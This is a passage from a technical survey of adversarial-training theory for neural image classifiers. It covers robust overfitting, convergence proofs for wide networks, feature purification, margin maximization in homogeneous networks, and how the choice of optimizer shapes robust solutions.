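All three runs used weight averaging, so averaging alone had left a rise of 9 points. They also all ran for 400 epochs with the same number of images per epoch, but they differed in how often the network trained on each image. Without generated images, it trained on every image 400 times. With a million, it trained on each original about 120 times and each generated one about 14 times. This suggests that the damage comes more from repeatedly fitting the same examples than from the number of steps. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs lowered the final robust error from 35.2% to 31.6%.

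Without such data, robust overfitting remains a problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists it as a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly fix.

### The puzzle for margin theory

The rise in robust test error needs explaining because, on robustly separable data, longer adversarial training moves a linear classifier toward the largest robust margin on the training set. If deep networks behave similarly, longer training should move the decision boundary farther from each training image.

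Part of the difficulty is that the theorems on adversarial training apply only to the training set, not to new images. The same is true of the theorems on ordinary training, but test error seldom rises there, so an explanation of robust overfitting has to account for the difference.

In the ResNet-18 of Wu and colleagues, robust overfitting also started long before the margin theorems could apply. The theorems describe what happens once training has made every training image's score under attack positive. This network had its best robust test error at epoch 103, and around that time it correctly classified only about 60% of the training images under attack. At the end of training it still got 16% of them wrong, so its smallest score under attack was negative throughout.

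Wang and colleagues' Wide ResNet came closer to meeting the theory's conditions. When they trained it without generated images, its training loss approached zero in the last epochs, but its final robust test error was about 54% after either 400 or 800 epochs.

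## 2019 to 2025: When adversarial training of neural networks reaches low robust loss

The margin theorems apply to a neural network only after training brings its robust loss close to zero. That loss isn't convex in the weights, so training could stall at a poor solution, and ruling this out requires a proof.

The attack adds a second difficulty because PGD may jump to a very different perturbation after a tiny change in the weights, so the loss that training lowers in practice may not be continuous. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) handled both difficulties for extremely wide networks in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*.

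### Networks so wide that they are almost linear

In a very wide network, each weight has to move only slightly for the output to change a lot. Near the random starting weights W₀, the output is then almost linear in the weights W:

$$f(W,x)\approx f(W_0,x)+\langle\nabla_W f(W_0,x),\,W-W_0\rangle .$$

Theorists call this the lazy or neural tangent kernel regime. The right side is still nonlinear in the input x, so the network can have curved decision boundaries. But for fixed perturbed examples, a loss that is convex in the network's output is now nearly convex in W.

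Gao and colleagues treat training as a repeated game. In round t the attack picks the perturbed examples, which fixes a loss function L_t, and training takes one gradient step of size η on it. Let W* be any fixed network near the start, B its distance from W₀, and G a bound on the length of the gradients. Expanding the squared distance from W_t to W*, using convexity and summing over T rounds gives, up to the error of the linear approximation,

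$$\frac1T\sum_t L_t(W_t)\le\frac1T\sum_t L_t(W^*)+\frac{B^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

The first term on the right is at most the robust loss of W*, because robust loss is measured under the worst attack. The other two terms vanish with small steps and long training. So if any network near the starting point has almost no robust loss, training also reaches a low loss.

The argument works for any attack, even a discontinuous or bad one, but the guarantee covers only the attack used in training, not stronger ones. Because the guarantee bounds an average over the run, it implies that at least one set of weights reached during training is good, but not necessarily the last.

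It remains to show that a robust network exists near the initialization. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, Gao and colleagues assume that the infinitely wide version can fit the perturbed data. They prove this assumption for one activation, the squared ReLU, if the perturbation sets of differently labeled examples don't overlap, even after reflection through the origin. The required width then grows like $\tau^{-(d+1)}$, where d is the input dimension and τ is the target loss. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and τ = 0.1, this is about 10⁷⁸⁵ neurons, ignoring constant factors.

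### A lookup table near the starting point

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on d for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks and ℓ2 perturbations. They scale every input to length 1 and assume that any two training inputs, even with the same label, are at least s apart, with s greater than 2ε. Their robust function is

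$$f^*(x)=\sum_i y_i\,q(\langle x_i,x\rangle),$$

where q is a polynomial close to 1 when x is within ε of x_i and close to 0 when x is within ε of any other training input. In effect f* looks up the nearest training example and returns its label.

The inner product of two unit vectors depends only on the distance between them, so it is at least 1 − ε²/2 in the first case and at most 1 − (s − ε)²/2 in the second. So q must rise from 0 to 1 over a gap of s(s − 2ε)/2, and a narrower gap requires a polynomial of higher degree. With c = s(s − 2ε), the degree is at most (24/c) ln(48n/τ). The coefficients can grow exponentially with the degree, and the width needed to approximate f* near the random start is polynomial in d and $(n/\tau)^{1/c}$.

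The term "polynomial" understates how large the bounds can be. For 50,000 examples with s = 1.2, ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the bound on the degree is about 309 and the bound on the coefficients is around 10⁵⁵⁸. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the required width stays exponential in 1/c even as ε goes to zero, whereas ordinary training needs a width only polynomial in 1/c.

The trained network also doesn't have to resemble f*. The game argument uses the lookup table only as the comparison W*, and many other networks could have the same low loss. The theorem also fixes τ first and then requires a network wide enough to reach it. It doesn't cover a single network whose loss goes to zero. Under the logistic loss, that network's weights would move arbitrarily far from where they started and leave the near-linear regime.

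A family of models needs extra capacity if it has to fit every possible dataset robustly. Gao and colleagues place d points so close together that, however one divides them into two groups, two disjoint balls of radius ε can each hold one group. A model family that can label any two such balls as required can therefore label the d points in every possible way. Repeating this in n/2 places gives nd/2 points that the family can label in every possible way, so its VC dimension must be at least nd/2, or about 77 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Ordinary fitting needs a VC dimension of only about n log n. Real images and labels are less arbitrary, so fitting them robustly may take less capacity.

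### Why low training loss near the start is not enough

Both proofs cover only training examples. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) extends the near-linear analysis to new data, but it stops training early and so doesn't cover the late phase, when robust overfitting appears.

Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, cite a 2022 proof that the lazy regime is at odds with robustness, and conclude that Gao and colleagues' assumption of a robust network near initialization is invalid. This conclusion is too broad, because Zhang and colleagues construct a network near initialization that is robust on the training set. The objection is much stronger for new data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, describe a data distribution on which every near-linear network of polynomial width has a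 robust error of at least about one half, which is no better than guessing. A network that changes its features during training can learn the same task robustly.

### Feature purification

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, an input is a sum of a few building blocks plus noise:

$$x=\sum_j z_jM_j+\xi .$$

The M_j are d perpendicular unit vectors, and only about k of the coefficients z_j are nonzero, with k much smaller than d. The label is the sign of ⟨w*,z⟩, where all entries of w* have similar sizes. A linear classifier can learn this when there is no noise, but an ℓ2 perturbation of size about 1/√d, spread over all the M_j, flips most of its predictions. A robust classifier ignores any M_j whose coefficient is too small to be one of the nonzero z_j. A two-layer ReLU network can do this with a threshold in each neuron.

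Ordinary training almost finds that classifier. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that many neurons each single out one block but also pick up a small amount of all the others:

$$w_i\approx M_j+\Theta\!\left(\frac kd\right)\sum_{j'\ne j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'} .$$

They call the second term a dense mixture. It accumulates because every gradient step adds some of the direction Σ w*_j M_j, which correlates with the label on average. Clean inputs contain few blocks, so the mixture barely changes the network's output on them, and ordinary training does not remove it.

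An attacker can use the mixture, though. With d = 1,000,000 and k = 145, and ignoring constants, the mixture changes a neuron's response to a clean input by about k/d, or 0.00015. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 1/√k ≈ 0.083 along the mixture changes it by about 0.012. This shift has the same sign in all of the roughly 145 neurons that respond to the input, so the total is about 1.7, enough to overturn a clean score of order 1.

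Adversarial training adds such perturbations to the data, so the mixtures now raise the loss and gradient descent shrinks them. The network still relies on the same blocks as before. The weights change very little, yet the robust error falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero for a suitable range of perturbation radii. Training with a single-step gradient attack is enough to make the network robust to every perturbation of the same size.

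This result gives much more information about the solution than a bound on the loss does, but it doesn't identify a limit that training converges to. The theorem covers training for a set time, with an explicit penalty on the weights and with thresholds that follow a fixed schedule. It also covers training against weak attacks, which may not remove the whole mixture, so Allen-Zhu and Li say they can't characterize the final features exactly.

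Their adversarial training starts from the ordinarily trained network, so they can compare the network before and after. They report similar behavior in AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where most neurons' weights keep nearly the same direction through adversarial training. This may be partly because training starts from those weights.

### Robust and non-robust features

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, start from random weights and get a different result, in which the network changes which features it uses. They model an image as a set of patches. Each class has a robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches (such as a cat's ears), and a non-robust feature, which is faint but appears in many (such as its fur texture). The ℓ∞ radius roughly equals the strength of the non-robust feature, so an attack can erase that feature or replace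 it with another class's, but the robust feature survives.

Some networks fit the clean data with robust features and others with non-robust ones, so the loss alone doesn't determine which kind training finds. That also depends on the shape of the activation. These networks use a smoothed ReLU that is cubic for small positive inputs, so for weights of equal size, a feature of strength a in one patch adds a³ to the growth rate of a filter's weight on that feature.

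Suppose the robust feature has strength 4 in one patch and the non-robust feature has strength 1 in 1,000 patches.

| | Robust feature | Non-robust feature |
|---|---|---|
| Growth on clean images | 4³ = 64 | 1,000 × 1³ = 1,000 |
| Growth when an attack lowers every strength by 1 | 3³ = 27 | 0 |

On clean images, the weight on the non-robust feature grows far faster than the weight on the robust one. Once it is large enough to fit the labels, the gradient becomes small and the robust feature stays mostly unlearned. Li and Li prove that ordinary training has this outcome, and that adversarial training suppresses the non-robust features and strengthens the robust ones. Their attack takes one gradient step, so it weakens a feature only to the extent that the network already uses it. The second row of the table shows the extreme case.

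Li and Li's experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN support their account, but it conflicts with Allen-Zhu and Li's. Allen-Zhu and Li state that adversarial training neither adds new robust features nor removes existing ones, whereas in Li and Li's model it shifts the network from fragile features to robust ones. Each conclusion depends on the data model. Allen-Zhu and Li's data have only one set of useful features, so the network can become robust only by cleaning them up. Li and Li's data have two sets, and the fragile one is easier to learn.

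### Any width, but a weak notion of robustness

The next proof doesn't require a very wide network or a special initialization, but it assumes much simpler data. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) assume that a linear classifier separates the whole distribution with an ℓ2 margin γ greater than ε. They train the hidden layer of a two-layer network with leaky ReLU activations, which multiply negative inputs by a slope a between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero.

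The proof adapts the perceptron argument of Charles and colleagues. The argument still works here because the slope is never zero, so each step moves the weights towards a fixed good solution. The steps must then become small on average, which happens only when the scores under attack are mostly positive. If the attack always found the worst perturbation, this result would bound the robust error on new data at every width.

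PGD may miss the worst perturbation, and Mianjy and Arora's result for this case is weaker than it looks. They count an attack as successful only if it pushes the score, computed with the hidden weights scaled to unit length, below −β. For m neurons with output weights of size κ, their theorem requires β to be at least 2ε(1 − a)κ√m, but no perturbation of size ε can change that score by more than εκ√m. When the slope a is ½ or less, no attack on a correctly classified example can count as successful, so the theorem guarantees only ordinary accuracy. Practitioners usually choose slopes far below ½. A corollary allows any β above zero, but only by shrinking κ, which shrinks every score by the same factor.

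To prove that PGD makes progress, Mianjy and Arora also change the loss in the inner step, from log(1 + e^(−s)) to −log(1 + e^s) for a score s. The same perturbation maximizes both losses, but PGD can stall on the usual loss because its gradient vanishes when the network is confidently right. The gradient of the changed loss doesn't vanish there. On a network trained in the ordinary way to tell MNIST 0s from 1s, ℓ∞ PGD caused errors on 3.3% of images with the usual loss and 28.6% with the changed one. Using the changed loss during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made little difference.

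### Driving the robust loss to zero

Wang and colleagues come closest to the guarantee required for a theorem about the limit. They analyze standard adversarial training of a two-layer network with an exact inner step and ℓ2 perturbations. Each input is yμ plus random noise, where μ is a fixed signal, and a small share of the labels are wrong. For any target τ, the robust training loss is below τ after enough steps, and for ReLU networks the number of steps is of order 1/τ². The guarantee applies to the last weights, and the network doesn't have to get wider as τ shrinks.

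This is possible with wrong labels because the inputs have far more coordinates than there are examples, so random noise alone makes the training set separable. The theorem requires the number of coordinates, d, to exceed a multiple of n², where n is the number of training examples. By comparison, CIFAR-10 has 3,072 coordinates and 50,000 training images, so n² is 2.5 billion. For small enough perturbation radii, the robust error on new data stays near the share of wrong labels, so fitting those labels does little harm in this setting, unlike in the deep networks of Rice and colleagues. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to their data model and the limited radius.

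The proof also shows that, throughout training, no example's weight in the gradient exceeds another's by more than a constant factor, so all the examples, including the mislabeled ones, influence training by comparable amounts. This limits where the network's weights can go but doesn't determine their final direction.

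## 2022 to 2025: Margin maximization in deep linear and homogeneous networks

Theorists can describe the final direction of the weights for a large class of networks if the training loss gets low enough. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) showed this for ordinary training, and an adversarial version followed in 2022. Both results are weaker than the linear ones because they show only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions of a maximum-margin problem, and its margin can be far from the maximum.

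### Homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous of order k if multiplying all its parameters θ by a positive number a multiplies its output by $a^k$. A two-layer ReLU network without bias terms,

$$f(\theta;x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\langle w_j,x\rangle),$$

has order 2. With one neuron, w = 2 and v = 3, the output at x = 1 is 6, and doubling both weights raises it to 24. Adding a bias of 1 to the output breaks the pattern, because the output is then 7, and doubling all three parameters gives 26 instead of 28. Deep fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, and their order is the number of layers.

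As with a linear classifier, the length of θ doesn't affect the predictions. Write q_i(θ) for the score y_i f(θ;x_i). Lyu and Li compare directions by the normalized margin, which is the smallest score divided by $\|\theta\|_2^k$. Maximizing it is equivalent to solving

$$\min_\theta\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_i(\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

A KKT point of this problem is a θ that meets every constraint and also satisfies

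$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla q_i(\theta),\qquad\lambda_i\ge0,$$

where λ_i is zero unless q_i is exactly 1. For a linear classifier this is the balance condition that identifies the max-margin direction. The problem for a network isn't convex, so every optimum is a KKT point but a KKT point needn't be an optimum.

### Why the margin grows

Lyu and Li assume that the exponential loss summed over the training set, $S=\sum_i e^{-q_i}$, falls below 1 at some point during training. Each term is then also below 1, so every score $q_i$ is positive. From this assumption, they prove that the loss goes to zero.

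The normalized margin itself can dip for short periods, so the proof tracks a smoothed version,

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\log(1/S)}{\|\theta\|_2^k},$$

which is lower than the normalized margin by at most $\log n/\|\theta\|_2^k$. For gradient flow, the argument has four steps.

1. Homogeneity implies that ⟨θ,∇q_i⟩ = kq_i. Half the rate of change of ‖θ‖² is therefore $k\sum_i e^{-q_i}q_i$, which is at least kS log(1/S), so θ keeps getting longer.
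2. The loss S falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of θ. Part of that speed lengthens θ and the rest turns it.
3. Lengthening θ without turning it multiplies every score by the same factor as $\|\theta\|_2^k$, which can't lower γ̃. Turning reduces the loss further and so raises γ̃. With u for the direction θ/‖θ‖, the exact inequality is

$$\frac{d\log\tilde\gamma}{d\log\|\theta\|}\ \ge\ k\left\|\frac{du}{d\log\|\theta\|}\right\|^2 .$$

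4. The margin has an upper limit, but log‖θ‖ grows forever. The turning speed on the right must therefore come arbitrarily close to zero again and again. At those moments θ is nearly parallel to its own velocity, $\sum_i e^{-q_i}\nabla q_i$, which is approximately the KKT condition.

Lyu and Li conclude that every limit point of the weights' direction is the direction of a KKT point. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction converges. For ReLU networks, the theorem covers only gradient flow, because the version for gradient descent requires the network to be twice differentiable in its weights.

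Convergence is slow here too. The length of θ grows like $(\log t)^{1/k}$, so the scores grow only like log t. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs with a constant step size of 0.01 and reached a normalized margin of about 0.00018. When they enlarged the steps as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. The margin also kept rising in networks with bias terms, which the theorem doesn't cover.

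### Perturbations that do not depend on the scale of the weights

Lv and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to adversarial training. (The first author's name also appears as Lyu, as in Lyu and Zhu.) They considered gradient flow with perturbations from FGSM, PGD or the fast gradient method (FGM), which takes one step of ℓ2 length ε along the input gradient. The direction of the weights then approaches a KKT point of

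$$\min_\theta\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(\theta;x_i+\delta_i(\theta))\ge1\ \text{ for all } i,$$

where δ_i(θ) is the perturbation that the attack finds for example i at weights θ.

The margin argument requires the perturbed scores to be homogeneous, and they are if rescaling θ leaves the perturbations unchanged. For example, a single neuron with w = (3, −4) and v = 1 gives the input (2, −1), labeled +1, a score of 10. The input gradient is (3, −4), so FGM with ε = 0.5 moves the input by (−0.3, 0.4) and lowers the score to 7.5. Doubling all the weights makes the gradient (12, −16), but FGM divides the gradient by its length, so the perturbation stays the same. The clean score is now 40 and the perturbed score 30, both four times what they were.

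FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, which don't change when the weights are rescaled by a positive number. The PGD version in the theorem normalizes each step in one of these two ways. From the same starting point, its first step and the projection back into the ball are the same at every scale, so all the later steps are too. The argument would fail for an attack that used the raw gradient, because its step size would change with the scale of the weights.

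The perturbed loss must also fall below the threshold, which for logistic loss and 50,000 training images means an average of ln(2)/50,000, or about 0.000014, per image. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) make a similar assumption in *Transformed Low-Rank Parameterization Can Help Robust Generalization for Tensor Neural Networks*. They call it reasonable because adversarial training can typically fit the perturbed training set in practice. That is too optimistic for some standard runs. For example, Wu and colleagues' ResNet-18 never fitted all its perturbed training images.

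### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by m weight matrices in turn, with no activation function between them. It therefore computes a linear score ⟨β,x⟩, where β is the product of the matrices. Lv and Zhu proved that, on linearly separable data, adversarial training by gradient descent turns β towards the max-margin direction of the unperturbed data.

The deep linear result holds for ℓ2 perturbations but not in general for ℓ∞, so it does not contradict the finding of Li and colleagues that ℓ∞ perturbations change the direction.

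The constrained problem shows why. The smallest total squared weight that can produce a given β from m fully connected layers is $m\|\beta\|_2^{2/m}$. Minimizing the parameter norm is therefore the same as minimizing ‖β‖₂, and the problem becomes

$$\min_\beta\tfrac12\|\beta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle\beta,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|\beta\|_{p^*}\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

Li and colleagues derived this same problem for a single layer, so adding layers doesn't change the solution. At any depth, the direction of β approaches the ordinary max-margin direction with ℓ2 perturbations and the robust max-margin direction with ℓ∞ perturbations.

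This reasoning works only if the KKT point is the optimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) proved this for ordinary training of fully connected linear networks. In the limit, all layers have equal norms, and each weight matrix has rank one and aligns with its neighbours. The same alignment occurs under an exact attack, because the robust loss still depends on the weights only through β. The KKT condition for the first layer then reduces to the one for the problem in β, which is convex, so the KKT point is the optimum.

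Lyu and Zhu's follow-up, *Analyzing the Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training From a Generalized Margin Perspective* (2025), covers general ℓp perturbations for deep linear networks. It describes the limit as an interpolation between the ℓ2 problem and one with the attack's dual norm, similar to the mixture of norms that Li and colleagues found for one layer. This depends on the network being fully connected. In diagonal linear networks, for example, minimizing the parameter norm minimizes a different norm of β.

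### When the attack is not exact

Step 2 of the margin argument requires θ to follow the gradient of the loss whose decrease the proof measures. θ does follow it when the attack is exact, at least where the network is smooth enough for Danskin's theorem, because holding the worst δ fixed then gives that loss's gradient. The adversarial theorem is then essentially Lyu and Li's theorem applied to the worst-case scores, which are also homogeneous.

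FGSM and PGD generally don't find the exact worst perturbation, so changing the weights θ also changes the loss by moving the perturbation δ. The usual training loop ignores that effect. Wang and colleagues' version of the theorem for tensor networks includes it, because the flow follows the gradient of the perturbed loss with δ treated as a function of θ. They also require this loss to be locally Lipschitz, which rules out jumps.

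FGSM can violate that requirement in a network with only two neurons. Consider

$$f(x)=2\max(0,x-b)+\max(0,b-x),$$

where b comes from the weights on a second, constant input that the attacker can't change. The graph is a V with its lowest point at x = b. Let the training example be x = 0 with label +1, and let ε = 1.

| | b = 0.01 | b = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at x = 0 | −1 | 2 |
| FGSM moves the example to | x = 1 | x = −1 |
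| Score after FGSM | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| Score at the worst allowed point, x = b | 0 | 0 |

A tiny change in b halves the perturbed score, so the smoothed margin can drop suddenly. The proof therefore holds for ReLU networks trained in the usual loop with exact attacks, but not with FGSM or PGD as people run them.

The second limitation, shown in the last row, is that a KKT point of the constrained problem guarantees robustness only to the attack that defines the constraints. Scaling up the weights makes the score after FGSM arbitrarily large, but the worst allowed perturbation still reduces the score to zero.

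### KKT points that are not optimal

In ReLU networks, gradient flow can converge to a KKT point that isn't even a local optimum. Vardi and colleagues give an example with two positive training points, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), and two hidden neurons. Suppose the first neuron starts active on both points, with a positive output weight, and the second starts active on neither. The second neuron then gets no gradient and never changes. The first neuron alone must classify both points, and its weights turn towards (0, 1), the only direction that gives them equal positive outputs.

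The network could do much better by assigning one neuron to each point. The table compares the two solutions after scaling each so that its lowest training score is 1.

| | One neuron for both points | One neuron per point |
|---|---|---|
| Squared parameter norm, ordinary training | 8 | 3.88 |
| Squared parameter norm, ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.1 | 13.3 | 4.30 |
| ℓ2 distance at which the score reaches zero | 0.25 | 1.03 |

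Adversarial training can still end at the solution in the left column. This happens if the ℓ2 radius is below 0.25, the first neuron starts out active on every allowed perturbation of both points, and the second starts out active on none, so it still gets no gradient. That solution withstands any radius below 0.25, while another setting of the same network's weights would withstand a radius of 1.

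For the clean version, Vardi and colleagues note that standard random initializations meet the starting conditions with constant probability. They can also make the parameter norm at the KKT point arbitrarily many times larger than at the optimum by moving the two points closer to opposite directions. But a network with two neurons is much more likely than a wide one to leave a point to the wrong neuron, so the example is weak evidence of how often large networks get stuck.

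They also found that in a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, the KKT point that training converges to is a local optimum if every hidden neuron has a nonzero input on every training example. It may still not be a global optimum. The condition isn't enough for convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image, or in general for networks with three or more layers. These results are for ordinary training, which is adversarial training with ε = 0, so no theorem can guarantee optimality for all homogeneous networks at every radius ε.

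Wang and colleagues study networks for multi-channel data, such as video, and show that the global optimum of the adversarial margin problem has weights of approximately low rank. This result requires the network to be much deeper and wider than some smaller network that already fits the perturbed data. They also prove that low-rank weights give better bounds on robust error for new data. They infer that gradient flow tends towards low-rank networks, but their theorem shows only that it leads to a KKT point, which may not be the global optimum and so may not have low rank.

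### Small parameters and distance to the boundary

In a linear classifier, the margin in the optimization problem is also a distance in input space. For a network, the problem minimizes the length of the parameter vector, and the margin is less closely tied to distance in input space. Lyu and Li note that in a fully connected ReLU network, the normalized margin is a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance from a training point to the decision boundary. In the two-neuron example with ordinary training, the bounds are 0.125 and 0.26, while the actual distances are 0.25 and 1.03.

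Lyu and Li found that ℓ2 robustness improved noticeably on both training and test images as ordinary training continued, and suggested that longer training might make networks more robust. But training can increase the margin and still converge to a non-robust solution. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir identified datasets for which every KKT point of the ordinary margin problem for two-layer ReLU networks is non-robust, even though robust networks exist.

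The inputs have d coordinates and length √d, and are nearly perpendicular to each other. If m examples have a score of exactly 1 and each class makes up at least a fraction c of them, then a single perturbation, added to the negative examples and subtracted from the positive ones, flips the network's prediction on all m. Its length is at most of order √d/(c√m). With 100 such examples split evenly between the classes, that is about 20% of an input's length, ignoring constants. Nearly perpendicular inputs of this length are about 1.4√d apart, so a nearest-neighbor classifier would tolerate perturbations of about 70% of an input's length.

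The perturbation is effective because it points along the sum of the vectors y_i x_i. At a KKT point, each neuron's weights are a combination of training inputs, so a small movement against all of those inputs at once affects many neurons. These effects add up, so having more examples on the margin makes the network more fragile.

Training with an exact attack rules out such perturbations up to the attack's radius. Every KKT point of the adversarial problem gives the perturbed training points a score of at least 1, so the original training points are more than ε from the boundary. This guarantee covers only the training points and doesn't ensure any margin beyond ε. In the two-neuron example with ε = 0.1, training reaches a distance of 0.25, which is more than the guarantee requires but only about a quarter of what the other solution achieves.

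Changing the architecture can also make a network robust without training on adversarial examples. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Min and Vidal studied data made up of clusters with little correlation between them. On such data, ordinary gradient flow gives a non-robust two-layer ReLU network, but it gives a robust network when the ReLU is replaced with a polynomial version.

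### Other optimizers and other networks

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended Lyu and Li's theorem from gradient flow to steepest descent with infinitely small steps. Each method in this family increases a margin defined by its own norm, and any limit point is a KKT point of the corresponding margin-maximization problem. For linear classifiers, *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* gives an adversarial counterpart. For nonlinear networks, Lv and Zhu's theorem covers only gradient flow. With an exact attack, the worst-case scores are still homogeneous, so there is no obvious obstacle to extending the steepest-descent argument to them.

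Results for Adam and for Muon, a newer optimizer that equalizes the singular values of each matrix update, are harder to extend to adversarial training. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) relates the limits of both optimizers under ordinary training to KKT points of margin problems in which other norms can replace the ℓ2 norm, but it assumes a smooth network. An exact attack generally makes the worst-case score non-smooth even if the network is smooth, because the score has a kink wherever the worst perturbation switches from one point to another. Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient descent with finite steps has the same problem. Feng and Paudice solved it for linear classifiers with ℓ∞ perturbations, but their proof doesn't cover networks.

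Non-homogeneous networks are difficult to analyze even without an attack. In his 2022 survey, Vardi described the implicit bias of such networks, including ResNets, as not well understood. He cited one partial result suggesting that when a network is a sum of homogeneous parts of different orders, training may favor solutions that discard the part with the smallest order. An attack complicates the analysis further because rescaling the weights of such a network changes the balance between its parts. This can change the direction of the input gradient, so even FGSM and FGM perturbations are no longer scale-invariant. The networks in which Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting were all ResNets of this kind.

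## 2024: How the optimizer and the architecture change the robust solution

Different optimizers can reach different solutions when lowering the robust loss. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis and colleagues identified the solutions that a family of optimizers converges to for linear classifiers on robustly separable data. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, the solution that gradient descent finds is often not the most robust of these on new examples.

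### Where other optimizers end up

Steepest descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of step length, measured in some norm ℓr. With r = 2 this is gradient descent. With r = 1 it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry in absolute value. With r = ∞ it is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the signs of the gradient. If the gradient is (3, −1), the three methods move the weights along (−3, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1).

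The theorem covers the exponential loss, any starting point and infinitely small steps. Under ℓp perturbations, steepest descent in the ℓr norm drives

$$\frac{\min_i y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}}{\|w\|_r}$$

to its largest possible value, ρr. The ratio is the robust margin with the optimizer's norm in the denominator. The proof follows the one that Li and colleagues gave for gradient descent, but measures distances in the ℓr norm. (The theorem as stated includes ε = γp, but the proof needs the loss to reach zero, which can't happen at that radius.)

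As with gradient descent, the limit also minimizes a mixture of two norms,

$$\|w\|_r+\mu\|w\|_{p^*}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1\ \text{ for all } i,$$

and the calculation used for r = 2 gives μ = ε/ρr. If r = p*, the mixture is just a multiple of the ℓp* norm. The robust margin is then the ℓp margin minus ε, so the optimizer approaches the classifier with the largest ℓp margin at every separable radius. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the optimizer that does this is coordinate descent. The radius drops out altogether, so coordinate descent on clean data approaches the same margin.

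The three methods converge to different limits on Feng and Paudice's two-point dataset, which has positive examples at (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2). The table gives these limits under ℓ∞ perturbations with ε = 1/8.

| Optimizer | Norm of the optimizer | Limit direction | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | (0.949, 0.316) | 0.4375 |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.375 |

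For ε between 1/4 and 1/2, all three methods converge to (1, 0).

Such agreement at large radii has a general explanation. At ε = γp, no classifier has a positive robust margin, and those with the largest ℓp margin have a robust margin of exactly zero. Dividing that margin by any norm still gives zero, so the same classifiers are optimal for every r. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimizer stops mattering at this radius. This is true if only one direction has the largest ℓp margin, but several can tie. With a single positive example at (1, 1), every direction with nonnegative weights has the largest ℓ∞ margin. Gradient descent from zero gives (1, 1), while coordinate descent approaches (1, 0) if it always breaks ties in favor of the first weight.

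### A bound for new data

A larger margin on the training set doesn't by itself make a classifier robust on new examples. Learning theorists bound the gap between training and test performance using the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can match random ±1 labels on the training inputs. A lower complexity gives a tighter bound.

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) studied linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attack. If the class limits the ℓr norm of the weights, its complexity under attack has to grow with a power of the input dimension d, unless r = 1. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extended the analysis to every ℓp attack. In the form that Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, restate, the complexity of the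 class with ‖w‖r ≤ W is at most

$$R+\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\,\max\!\big(d^{\,1/p^*-1/r},\,1\big),$$

where R is the complexity without an attack and n is the number of examples. A lower bound matches this to within a factor of about 2.4.

The second term arises because an attack subtracts ε‖w‖p* from every score. Random labels are rarely balanced. When there are more −1s than +1s, a model can match them better by lowering all its scores together, which it can do by increasing ‖w‖p*. The typical imbalance, as a share of n, is about 1/√n. The factor containing d is the largest ℓp* norm that a vector of ℓr norm 1 can have. For ℓ∞ attacks, p* is 1, and a vector of ℓ2 norm 1 can have an ℓ1 norm as large as √d, which is 28 for a 784-pixel MNIST image. Limiting the ℓ1 norm of w instead of its ℓ2 norm removes this factor.

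Both earlier papers therefore favored limiting the ℓp* norm during training. Yin and colleagues also found in experiments that an ℓ1 penalty could reduce the error under attack. But the bound also contains W, and a good classifier may need a much larger W in one norm than in another.

### Four kinds of data

To account for this, Tsilivis and colleagues assume that some true weight vector w* labels every example correctly under every allowed perturbation. They then bound the robust test error of the classifier with the largest robust margin. For ℓ∞ perturbations, leaving out constants and a term for the confidence level, the bounds are

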